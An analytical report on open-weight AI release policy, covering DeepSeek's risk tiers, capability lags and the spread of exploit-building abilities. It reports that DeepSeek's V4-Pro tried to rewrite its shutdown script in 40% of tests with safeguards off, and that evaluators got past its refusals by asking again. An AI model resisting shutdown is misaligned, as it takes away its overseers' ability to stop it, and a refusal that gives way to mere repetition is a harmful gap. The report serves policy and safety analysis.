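The first few of the 16 open problems that Casper and colleagues list concern data filtering. They include how to filter across many languages and kinds of data, and whether a model can piece together a dangerous ability from harmless documents. Other problems concern training methods that make a model harder to alter, better tests of altered models, and ways to trace where a model has spread. The researchers think that enough further training will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make harmful training burdensome.

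They also return to staged release, the approach OpenAI took with GPT-2. A developer can first offer a model through its own servers and watch how people use it, then improve the safeguards before publishing the weights, or decide not to publish them. This is more useful than it was in 2019, because hosted services now have many users whose behaviour can reveal problems. But it depends on the developer being willing to withhold the weights.

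### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, one of the main Chinese developers of open-weight models, publicly stated for the first time when it would withhold a model's weights, in a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The next day, the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* that the document was no longer on the company's website, although other people had saved copies. The article gave no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek has withdrawn the policy or is revising it.

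Other Chinese developers had also become more cautious. Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.3 earlier in the year, and Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent had recently announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models. DeepSeek's policy is an internal company framework, separate from any Chinese government decision on open weights.

DeepSeek starts by assessing four areas of risk:

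- large-scale cyberattacks;
- chemical and biological weapons, from design and acquisition to use;
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception that sways large groups or important decision-makers;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model.

In each area, DeepSeek's testers first ask what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and then whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek separates ability from tendency because a model that can deceive people but isn't inclined to is a different case from one that does. The distinction is less reassuring for published weights, since users can retrain the model.

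According to ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek then decides separately whether to release the weights of a model it has approved for its website and paid interface. Before publishing any weights, it also tests the model with the server-side safeguards switched off.

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, published an evaluation of V4-Pro that DeepSeek had commissioned. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests with the provider's safeguards off, compared with 12% with them on. Testing only the hosted service would have missed most of this behaviour.

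DeepSeek next assigns the model a tier in each risk area by comparing it with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. Zhao (赵, 2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, reports that DeepSeek does not use overall rankings to assign tiers, which makes sense because a model with mediocre general scores may still be unusually good at hacking.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
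|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary risk assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, risk-reduction measures, tests without server-side safeguards, consideration of a staged release, committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that finds a margin of safety, recorded internally, and committee approval |

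The red-line analysis is the part of the policy that does not depend on other companies' models. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory that sets five across the four areas. For each one, reviewers consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it and which abilities would enable the harm. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to Phoenix Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

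For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritizes measures that remain effective after release. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng [程], 2026) gives the fullest account of these requirements. Trained refusals would hardly qualify, but filtered training data might. DeepSeek says it cleans and filters its data, though Cheng doesn't specify which subjects DeepSeek removes.

The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also promises to keep the staff who evaluate a model independent of those who manage its release. Even so, the people who choose the tests, judge the margin of safety and approve the result all work for a company that gains users by publishing strong models.

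Outsiders will be able to check only part of this. DeepSeek says that each model card, the document published with a model, will list the risks assessed, summarise the test results and give reasons for the release. But the company relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its analyses of the safety margin. If DeepSeek released an L3 model, outsiders would learn that the company was satisfied with the margin but might not learn how wide it was.

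### A laptop model under DeepSeek's rules

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model with 28 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. It completes 45% of a set of hacking tasks. The strongest open-weight model, with 743 billion parameters, completes 60%, and the best closed model completes 90%. The small model is weaker than the strongest open-weight one, so it falls in L1 for cyberattacks. If the same is true in the other three areas, DeepSeek can publish the weights after an ordinary assessment, without a red-line analysis or committee vote.

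If the model instead completed 65% of the hacking tasks, it would be in L2 for cyberattacks, and the release would go to the committee however weak the model was in biology.

In the first case, though, far more people can run the small model than the large one DeepSeek compared it with. The small one runs at home, while most users of the large one have to rent a server. If completing 40% of the tasks is enough for a model to seriously help criminals, both models can do so. Releasing the small one would give that help to people who don't want a cloud company to know what they are doing, but it would still count under the policy as the least worrying kind of release.

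A model's size and the hardware it runs on don't appear to affect its tier. In Cheng's account, the parameter count comes up only as one of the facts that DeepSeek will state in the model card. Liu reports that the company recognises that risk depends partly on the resources a model can use and the setting in which people deploy it. Reviewers could therefore consider laptops as part of the setting in a red-line analysis, but they carry out that analysis only from L2 upwards. The policy mentions running models locally only as a benefit, because it lets users keep control of their data.

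That benefit is real, and a rule that treated every small model as dangerous would stop many harmless releases. Most models that fit on a laptop are in L1 because they aren't very capable. The problem is limited to models that have crossed a red line but are less capable than another open-weight model. DeepSeek's ordinary assessment might catch such a model, since the company says it won't release any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But the accounts of the policy don't include the requirements for that assessment.

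### The ratchet objection

A relative test can permit more over time even if nobody changes the rules. Take a model that scores 70 on some measure of dangerous ability. Its tier depends on when the developer wants to publish it:

| When the developer applies the test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Tier of the model that scores 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 70 | L3 |
| June | 60 | 85 | L2 |
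| December | 75 | 90 | L1 |

The model is just as dangerous in December as in January, but other companies' progress has moved it from the strictest tier to the loosest. It moved to L2 when a closed developer improved a model that the public could use only behind safeguards, and then to L1 when someone else published stronger weights.

Critics of marginal-risk tests worry most that small increases in risk will add up. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a scale where 100 is seriously dangerous. One developer releases a model that scores 65 and argues, correctly, that it adds only five points. A competitor then uses that model as its baseline and releases one that scores 70. After eight such releases, the public has a model that scores 100, though no developer added more than five points. Each developer can also argue that its competitors would have gone ahead anyway.

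DeepSeek's policy has two partial defences against this. According to Cheng, its risk assessments record a model's cumulative contribution to the danger as well as its marginal one, so reviewers should notice when small increases add up to a large one. An L2 model also has to pass the red-line analysis, which uses a fixed standard. If DeepSeek applied that standard strictly, it would refuse to take the last step to 100. But its policy can't stop a competitor from taking that step, and afterwards any weaker DeepSeek model would be in L1, even one that scored 99.

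Comparison with closed models has also become a worse guide to safety since OpenAI tested gpt-oss. In 2025 o3 was below OpenAI's High threshold, so a model weaker than o3 was probably acceptable in absolute terms. By September 2026 OpenAI's Astra had crossed its higher Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model somewhat weaker than Astra could still be extremely dangerous if anyone could download it, and under DeepSeek's rules it might be only in L2. Judging whether it was safe to release would then depend almost entirely on the red-line analysis.

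Defenders of relative tests reply that refusing a release achieves little once an equally capable model is public. An attacker would download that model instead, while researchers and businesses would lose one they might have preferred. Gokaslan and Cohen's replica of GPT-2 put OpenAI in roughly this position in 2019. A developer that alone held to a fixed limit would lose users to less careful competitors and might lose influence over the rest of the industry.

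This reply is persuasive when the two models are alike in every way that matters to an attacker. If a 28-billion-parameter model past the red line is already widely available, releasing a second with the same abilities adds little danger. The second might add some if it were easier to alter or worked better in other languages, but the first release would still have done most of the damage.

The reply is much weaker when the public model needs a data centre and the new one runs on a laptop. An attacker could have rented a server for the large model, but the hosting company might have noticed the attack or helped the police afterwards. Publishing the small model lets attackers avoid the hosting company, so it adds to the danger even if the best public model is no more capable than before. Kapoor and colleagues' test can account for this because it covers how well existing defences work, including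 a host's ability to close accounts. DeepSeek's tiers leave it out because they compare only ability.

DeepSeek could correct this by also comparing each small model with the best open-weight model that runs on similar hardware. If the strongest existing laptop model completed 35% of the hacking tasks, the one that completed 45% would be in L2 and need a red-line analysis. Developers often release better small models, so this would create more work for the committee, mostly on models that turned out to be harmless. It would take less work to keep the tiers as they are but check every model against the red lines, including those in L1.

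## How long a capability takes to reach home hardware

A developer that withholds a dangerous model's weights gains time, but a competitor may eventually publish a model that can do the same things. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. By most measures in 2026, open-weight models of any size were three to seven months behind. Models that fit on a gaming card were six to twelve months behind in 2025, on benchmarks that probably overstate their ability. The ability to carry out many hours of work alone may take closer to two years to reach a home computer.

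### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple account of why abilities spread. They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts that money into operations at current chip prices, and f_a converts operations into performance using current training methods. Chips get cheaper and methods improve, so both functions rise over time. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year and more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. This lets the biggest spenders move ahead while others reach their earlier level.

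By their figures, the operations per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of reaching a given accuracy about every six and a half months. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would reach the same performance about three and a half years later.

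For a fixed threshold, only the access effect matters. The leader crosses the threshold first, smaller companies follow, and eventually individuals can too. The leader's further progress doesn't reverse this, although it may help defenders. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could find software vulnerabilities before weaker models exploit them. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one designed.

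The basic model assumes everyone benefits equally from better methods and budgets stay constant. In practice, leading companies keep many methods secret and increase their spending faster than others, which slows the followers down. Publishing weights has the opposite effect because anyone who downloads a model avoids the cost of training it. The delay therefore depends on when some company publishes a model that is capable enough and small enough to run on home hardware, which can happen long before a hobbyist could afford to train one.

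Some dangerous capabilities may also first appear in small models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological design tools could help people develop weapons. Such tools might reach home hardware almost as soon as they are developed.

### Open-weight models of any size

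Epoch AI calculated the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. This method favors open-weight models, because it counts one as caught up even if it scores higher in only 5% of resampled versions of the data. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average to six months. An earlier Epoch analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

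*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the newest figure. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. A lag measured on release day is therefore shorter than the average lag.

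Developers can train their models to do well on public benchmarks, which makes all these estimates doubtful. An analysis posted on an internet forum in 2026 tried to measure the effect with nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions are not freely available. It defined the lag as the number of months between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model first doing so. The lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. However, some of the private benchmarks were only partly private. Testers also often ran the open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up could have lowered the scores and exaggerated the lag.

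Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used different benchmarks for each period of AI development and found that open-weight models took about half as long to catch up in each new period. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, but only 4.8 to 6 months to match the first models that worked well as agents. The forum analysis found that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

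Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, shows that the measured lag depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. On one well-known index, the lag had been shrinking so steadily that a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. For that date, Raschka found a lag of 93 days on a related index. Dborin had already doubted the forecast in June, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period.

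A model that has caught up on benchmarks may still be less useful. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the combined measure that Cloutier and colleagues used, but they preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software around it.

All these lags begin when the public first gets access to the closed model, but the developer has it earlier. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, so a company that finds a dangerous ability in testing could give defenders several more months to prepare.

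### The UK institute's cyber tests

General benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether a model has crossed a red line on hacking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open-weight and closed models on cyberattacks. It covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model in this field when it came out.

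The main test had 70 tasks, including finding and exploiting software flaws, taking compiled programs apart to see how they work, attacking websites and breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

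GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack alone on simulated networks. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to break into completely. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models for hacking.

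AISI concluded from the two kinds of test that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with the six to ten months it had measured internally for models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the network results because it has fewer networks than tasks. The network results also don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going.

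The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. These are AISI's estimates at the developers' advertised prices:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One task: Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| One task: Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |
| One 100-million-token network attack: Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | about $85 | about $46 |
| One 100-million-token network attack: Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and V4-Pro | about $85 | $1.19 |

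The task prices cover only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. An attacker could run V4-Pro on such a task about 44 times for the cost of running Opus 4.5 once. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly when it involved reverse-engineering a program, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

AISI lists several limits. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated networks had no defenders or security software, and attackers weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The results cover only cyberattacks. AISI also found unusually large jumps in ability in two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It doesn't treat the four-month lag as a forecast of when open-weight models will match them.

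Other tests gave broadly similar results. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index. The lag may therefore have stopped narrowing after AISI's study, although AISI and Epoch used different tests.

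These lags apply to models that are far too large for a gaming card. DeepSeek's smaller version, V4 Flash, already has 284 billion parameters.

### Models that fit on a gaming card

Epoch AI measured the lag for consumer hardware in August 2025. It first calculated the largest model that would fit on a single Nvidia gaming card at four bits per parameter, leaving room for the text being processed and the supporting software. The limit was about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, and about 40 billion for its successor, the 32 GB RTX 5090. Epoch AI then fitted one straight line to the top scores over time of models within these limits and another to the top scores of all models, and calculated the average distance between the lines in months.

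| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes on which of two answers is better | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1, for example, answered 75% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly in December 2024. In July 2025 the Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 74%.

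The three shorter lags are not fully independent evidence, because the index includes the other two tests. Epoch also warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. The lag on LM Arena, which has no fixed list of questions to prepare for, was about two-thirds longer than on GPQA-Diamond.

Epoch assumed that the model would handle about 8,000 tokens at a time. Reasoning models often write much more before they answer, and the memory they need grows with the text. Epoch estimates that 20,000 tokens would need 15 gibibytes, compared with about 6.6 for 8,000. On an RTX 5090, this would leave room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters, although compressing the stored text could make room for a larger one.

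Newer figures suggest that small models are still improving as quickly as before. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that would run at a usable speed on Apple's most expensive laptop, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026. Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 scored 46 and needed only 15 GB, while OpenAI's larger gpt-oss, the best laptop model in October 2025, needed 63 GB and scored 33.

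The scores come from full-precision models on servers, and a 4-bit copy run at home typically scores one to three points lower. The article describes the rise as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a model that scores 20 on such an index isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 10.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the best open-weight model of any size was three points behind the closed leader on a slightly later version of the index. The best model that ran on a single graphics processor was 23 points behind the leader. Fitting on one processor therefore accounted for much more of that gap than having public weights did. The laptop models had gained about two points a month between October and May. At that rate, single-processor models would need almost a year to reach September's top score, which is close to the upper end of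 Epoch's range.

### How fast models shrink

A large model's abilities reach a gaming card when developers learn to get the same performance from fewer parameters. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, measured this with scores for more than 5,000 models on a public Hugging Face leaderboard. Puri averaged each model's results on six benchmarks. For each date, Puri took the models that had passed a given average and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average of 35%, this size dropped about tenfold in a year, halving roughly every 3.6 months.

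Puri's January 2026 result is less current than its date suggests, since a Hugging Face leaderboard of this kind closed in February 2025, according to Epoch. The highest score Puri found was 52%, so a score of 35% was some way below the best open-weight models even then. Puri also acknowledges that many developers may have tuned their models to these benchmarks. The measure would also fall if people uploaded many variants of one good small model.

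An earlier study had arrived at almost the same rate by another method. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), from researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. A 10-billion-parameter model that performs like a 20-billion-parameter reference model has a density of two. The researchers plotted the highest density reached so far, ρ, against time t and fitted the line

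ln ρ = A × t + B

Density doubles at regular intervals because its logarithm rises in a straight line over time. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) puts the interval at about 3.3 months, based on 29 open base models (models not yet trained further as assistants). The Tsinghua researchers expected the trend to last for a considerable time, but conceded that nobody can yet accurately measure a model's absolute ability.

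The trend doesn't hold for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tests it on how well models remember facts, using a slightly longer doubling time of 3.5 months. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, larger models knew more, but newer models knew hardly any more than older ones of the same size. If the trend had held, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month, but the measured rise was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Developers had made small models better at reasoning but had found no way to store more facts in each parameter.

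A small model that reasons well may still lack obscure laboratory knowledge that a much larger model contains. This gap probably matters more for biological thresholds than for hacking. Documents or a search engine can supply some of the missing knowledge, as they can for a model trained on filtered data.

### From a trillion parameters to 40 billion

These rates allow a rough estimate of how long a large model's ability takes to reach a gaming card. Suppose an ability first appears in an open-weight model with one trillion parameters, and a 32 GB gaming card can hold 40 billion. The model has to shrink by a factor of

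1,000 billion ÷ 40 billion = 25

Halving its size repeatedly gets there in log₂ 25, or about 4.6, steps. If each halving takes 3.5 months, the whole process takes about 16 months. The answer depends heavily on the starting size and the rate:

| Parameters at the start | Reduction needed | Delay if size halves every 3.5 months | Delay if it halves every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 7.5 times | 10 months | 17 months |
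| 1 trillion | 25 times | 16 months | 28 months |
| 3 trillion | 75 times | 22 months | 37 months |

In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) made a similar forecast about a real model, GLM-5.2. Osman, who founded a company for running AI locally, expected a single RTX 5090 to run an equally capable model in roughly 18 months.

The 16-month estimate starts when the trillion-parameter model comes out. If that model trails closed models by four to seven months on hacking, as in AISI's tests, hacking ability would take 20 to 23 months to get from a closed model to a gaming card. The model on the card would also know much less than the trillion-parameter one. By the formula in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a model 25 times smaller scores about 21 percentage points lower on factual questions, and 16 months of progress would recover at most about two of those points.

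Epoch's estimate of 6 to 12 months is much shorter, mainly because Epoch compared scores and dates without considering how large the leading models were. If the model size needed for a given level of performance halves every 3.5 months, Epoch's four lags correspond to shrinking models of about 140 billion to 470 billion parameters down to 40 billion. The leading closed models may have been larger than that, but some of their size probably went into knowledge and skills that the benchmarks hardly test, so a small model can match their scores without matching all of their abilities.

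Distillation and reasoning also helped small models catch up quickly. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of its much larger R1. The small model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, the same as OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months earlier, at its highest setting. The densing law's figures come from base models, so they leave out most of these gains.

Better hardware shortened Epoch's lag as well. Moving from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 raised the size limit from 28 billion to 40 billion parameters, equivalent to almost two months of shrinkage in model size. The worked example assumes the card stays the same, but during the 16-month wait an attacker may be able to buy one with more memory, and could then run a model of the same ability sooner.

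### Long autonomous tasks

Most benchmarks in these comparisons test single questions or fairly short tasks. An attack on a company network may need dozens of steps, so small differences in reliability compound. If a model completes each step 99% of the time and can't recover from a failure, it finishes a 32-step attack in 72% of attempts. A model that completes each step 95% of the time finishes in 19%. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so the gap is usually smaller, but these two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

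AISI's results fit this pattern, with GLM-5.2 four months behind on separate tasks and almost seven on the simulated network. Mozilla's analysis of METR's data is evidence against it. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla found that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind on this measure, hardly more than on general benchmarks. At that lag, the leading closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. However, METR's tests mostly involve software, and Mozilla calls its calculation simplified.

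Long tasks face further limits on home hardware, because text takes up memory as it builds up and the model slows down. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that output on recent high-end Apple laptops slows by 30% to 50% after about 10,000 tokens. A gaming card that writes 30 tokens a second would need almost a day to produce the 2.5 million that AISI allowed for one attempt at a task, and more than five weeks for the 100 million allowed on the network. These times are upper limits, because much of an agent's total is text it reads, which a card processes faster than text it writes. Even so, an attacker at home would probably get fewer or shorter attempts than AISI's models had.

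The delay is therefore likely longest for a threshold like OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a model to attack well-protected systems without human help. It is shorter for a threshold that covers helping a person, who can take over when the model gets stuck. For some crimes, the delay may already be over. Puri estimated the computing needed to run campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and fake sexual images with models under 30 billion parameters, and found that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them, but cautioned that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough to carry them out.

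## Capabilities once held back reach downloadable models, April to September 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it could turn software flaws into working attacks. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which did nearly as well in Anthropic's own tests. GLM-5.3 is too large for a laptop. Models that fit on one have recognised some of the flaws Mythos Preview found, mostly when someone showed them the relevant piece of code, but the published tests don't show them building comparable attacks.

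### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Breaking into a computer through its software takes several skills. An attacker has to recognise a flaw, such as a program copying in more data than it has room for, and then build an exploit for it, usually to run commands on the target. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the flaw to a weakness in a padlock's design and the exploit to a lockpick that uses it. A full attack combines exploits with other work, such as stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine.

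Earlier models were much better at recognising flaws than at exploiting them. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, to write exploits for flaws it had found in Firefox, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did far better on the same flaws, and no public test of exploit-building was hard enough to measure its full ability.

Two harder tests appeared within weeks, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It has 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can.

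A program then checks for 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running any command inside V8, which is like taking over a browser tab. For the higher levels, the checker repeats the exploit with memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit that worked once by luck will fail. In six trials per flaw, Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it on any flaw in the same set-up, although one did so on two flaws when run with proprietary software around it.

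ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. The model has two hours to break into a running program and retrieve a secret value. Mythos Preview did this using the intended flaw on 157 tasks, and Opus 4.6 did so on 15. The testers had switched off some of the targets' usual defences, so the same flaws would be harder to exploit on a real system.

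Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks, but still judges Mythos Preview a big jump in exploit-building. Older benchmarks couldn't show the jump because the best models were already scoring near the maximum.

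### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model earned 21.4% of the available achievements on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The security companies Semgrep and Graphistry found GLM-5.2 competitive on some tasks that involved finding flaws and investigating incidents. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) concludes that the model was useful to a human analyst, but that the evidence did not show it matching Mythos at building exploits.

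Moonshot put Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability on 23 July, though neither institute had the power to stop the release. Unusually, this gave the public a government test before the weights were due to be released.

Kimi K3 earned 32% of the ExploitBench achievements, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it could not run arbitrary commands through any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so through 20 on average. The institutes also ran it on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

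Kimi K3 could take over the company network in The Last Ones even though it couldn't complete a single browser exploit. The network has a deliberate route through it and no defenders, and crossing it evidently doesn't require an exploit as difficult as the ones for V8. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. A red line drawn only at exploit-building would not cover a model like this, even though many small organisations have poorly defended networks.

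### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks while it finished its safety tests. During that time, selected security partners could use the model under controlled conditions. Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

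GLM-5.3's abilities were uneven, according to Z.ai's own figures in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly above the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4%, well below Mythos 5's 78.0%.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights. The delay could therefore help the partners, who had time to look for flaws in their own software, more than it improves safety after the download. Two weeks is a short head start, since many organisations take longer to install a routine update.

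*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai objected to that policy, arguing that a few closed companies should not decide who gets advanced cyber-defence tools, because open-source developers and small security teams need them too. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but they expect it to help malicious users significantly as well.

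### How close GLM-5.3 came

Anthropic published its analysis on 29 September, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) sets out the main figures. In 410 attempts each at ExploitBench, ten per flaw, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit 50 times (12%) and Mythos Preview 56 times (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks from other open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 scored zero.

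One of Anthropic's researchers also left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

CAISI had published its own assessment twelve days earlier. It called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best American models. The published ExploitBench results look quite different from one another:

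| Tester | What the result counts | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Developer's own score, as eWeek reports it | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| CAISI | Best of three attempts, with credit for partial exploits | 61.1% | 100% (best American score) |
| Anthropic | Complete exploits among all attempts | 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 (Mythos Preview) |

Anthropic counted only complete exploits, which makes both of its models look weaker than they do in CAISI's results. It also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model from April, while CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best model available in September. The results are therefore compatible. GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview, but closed models had improved since April.

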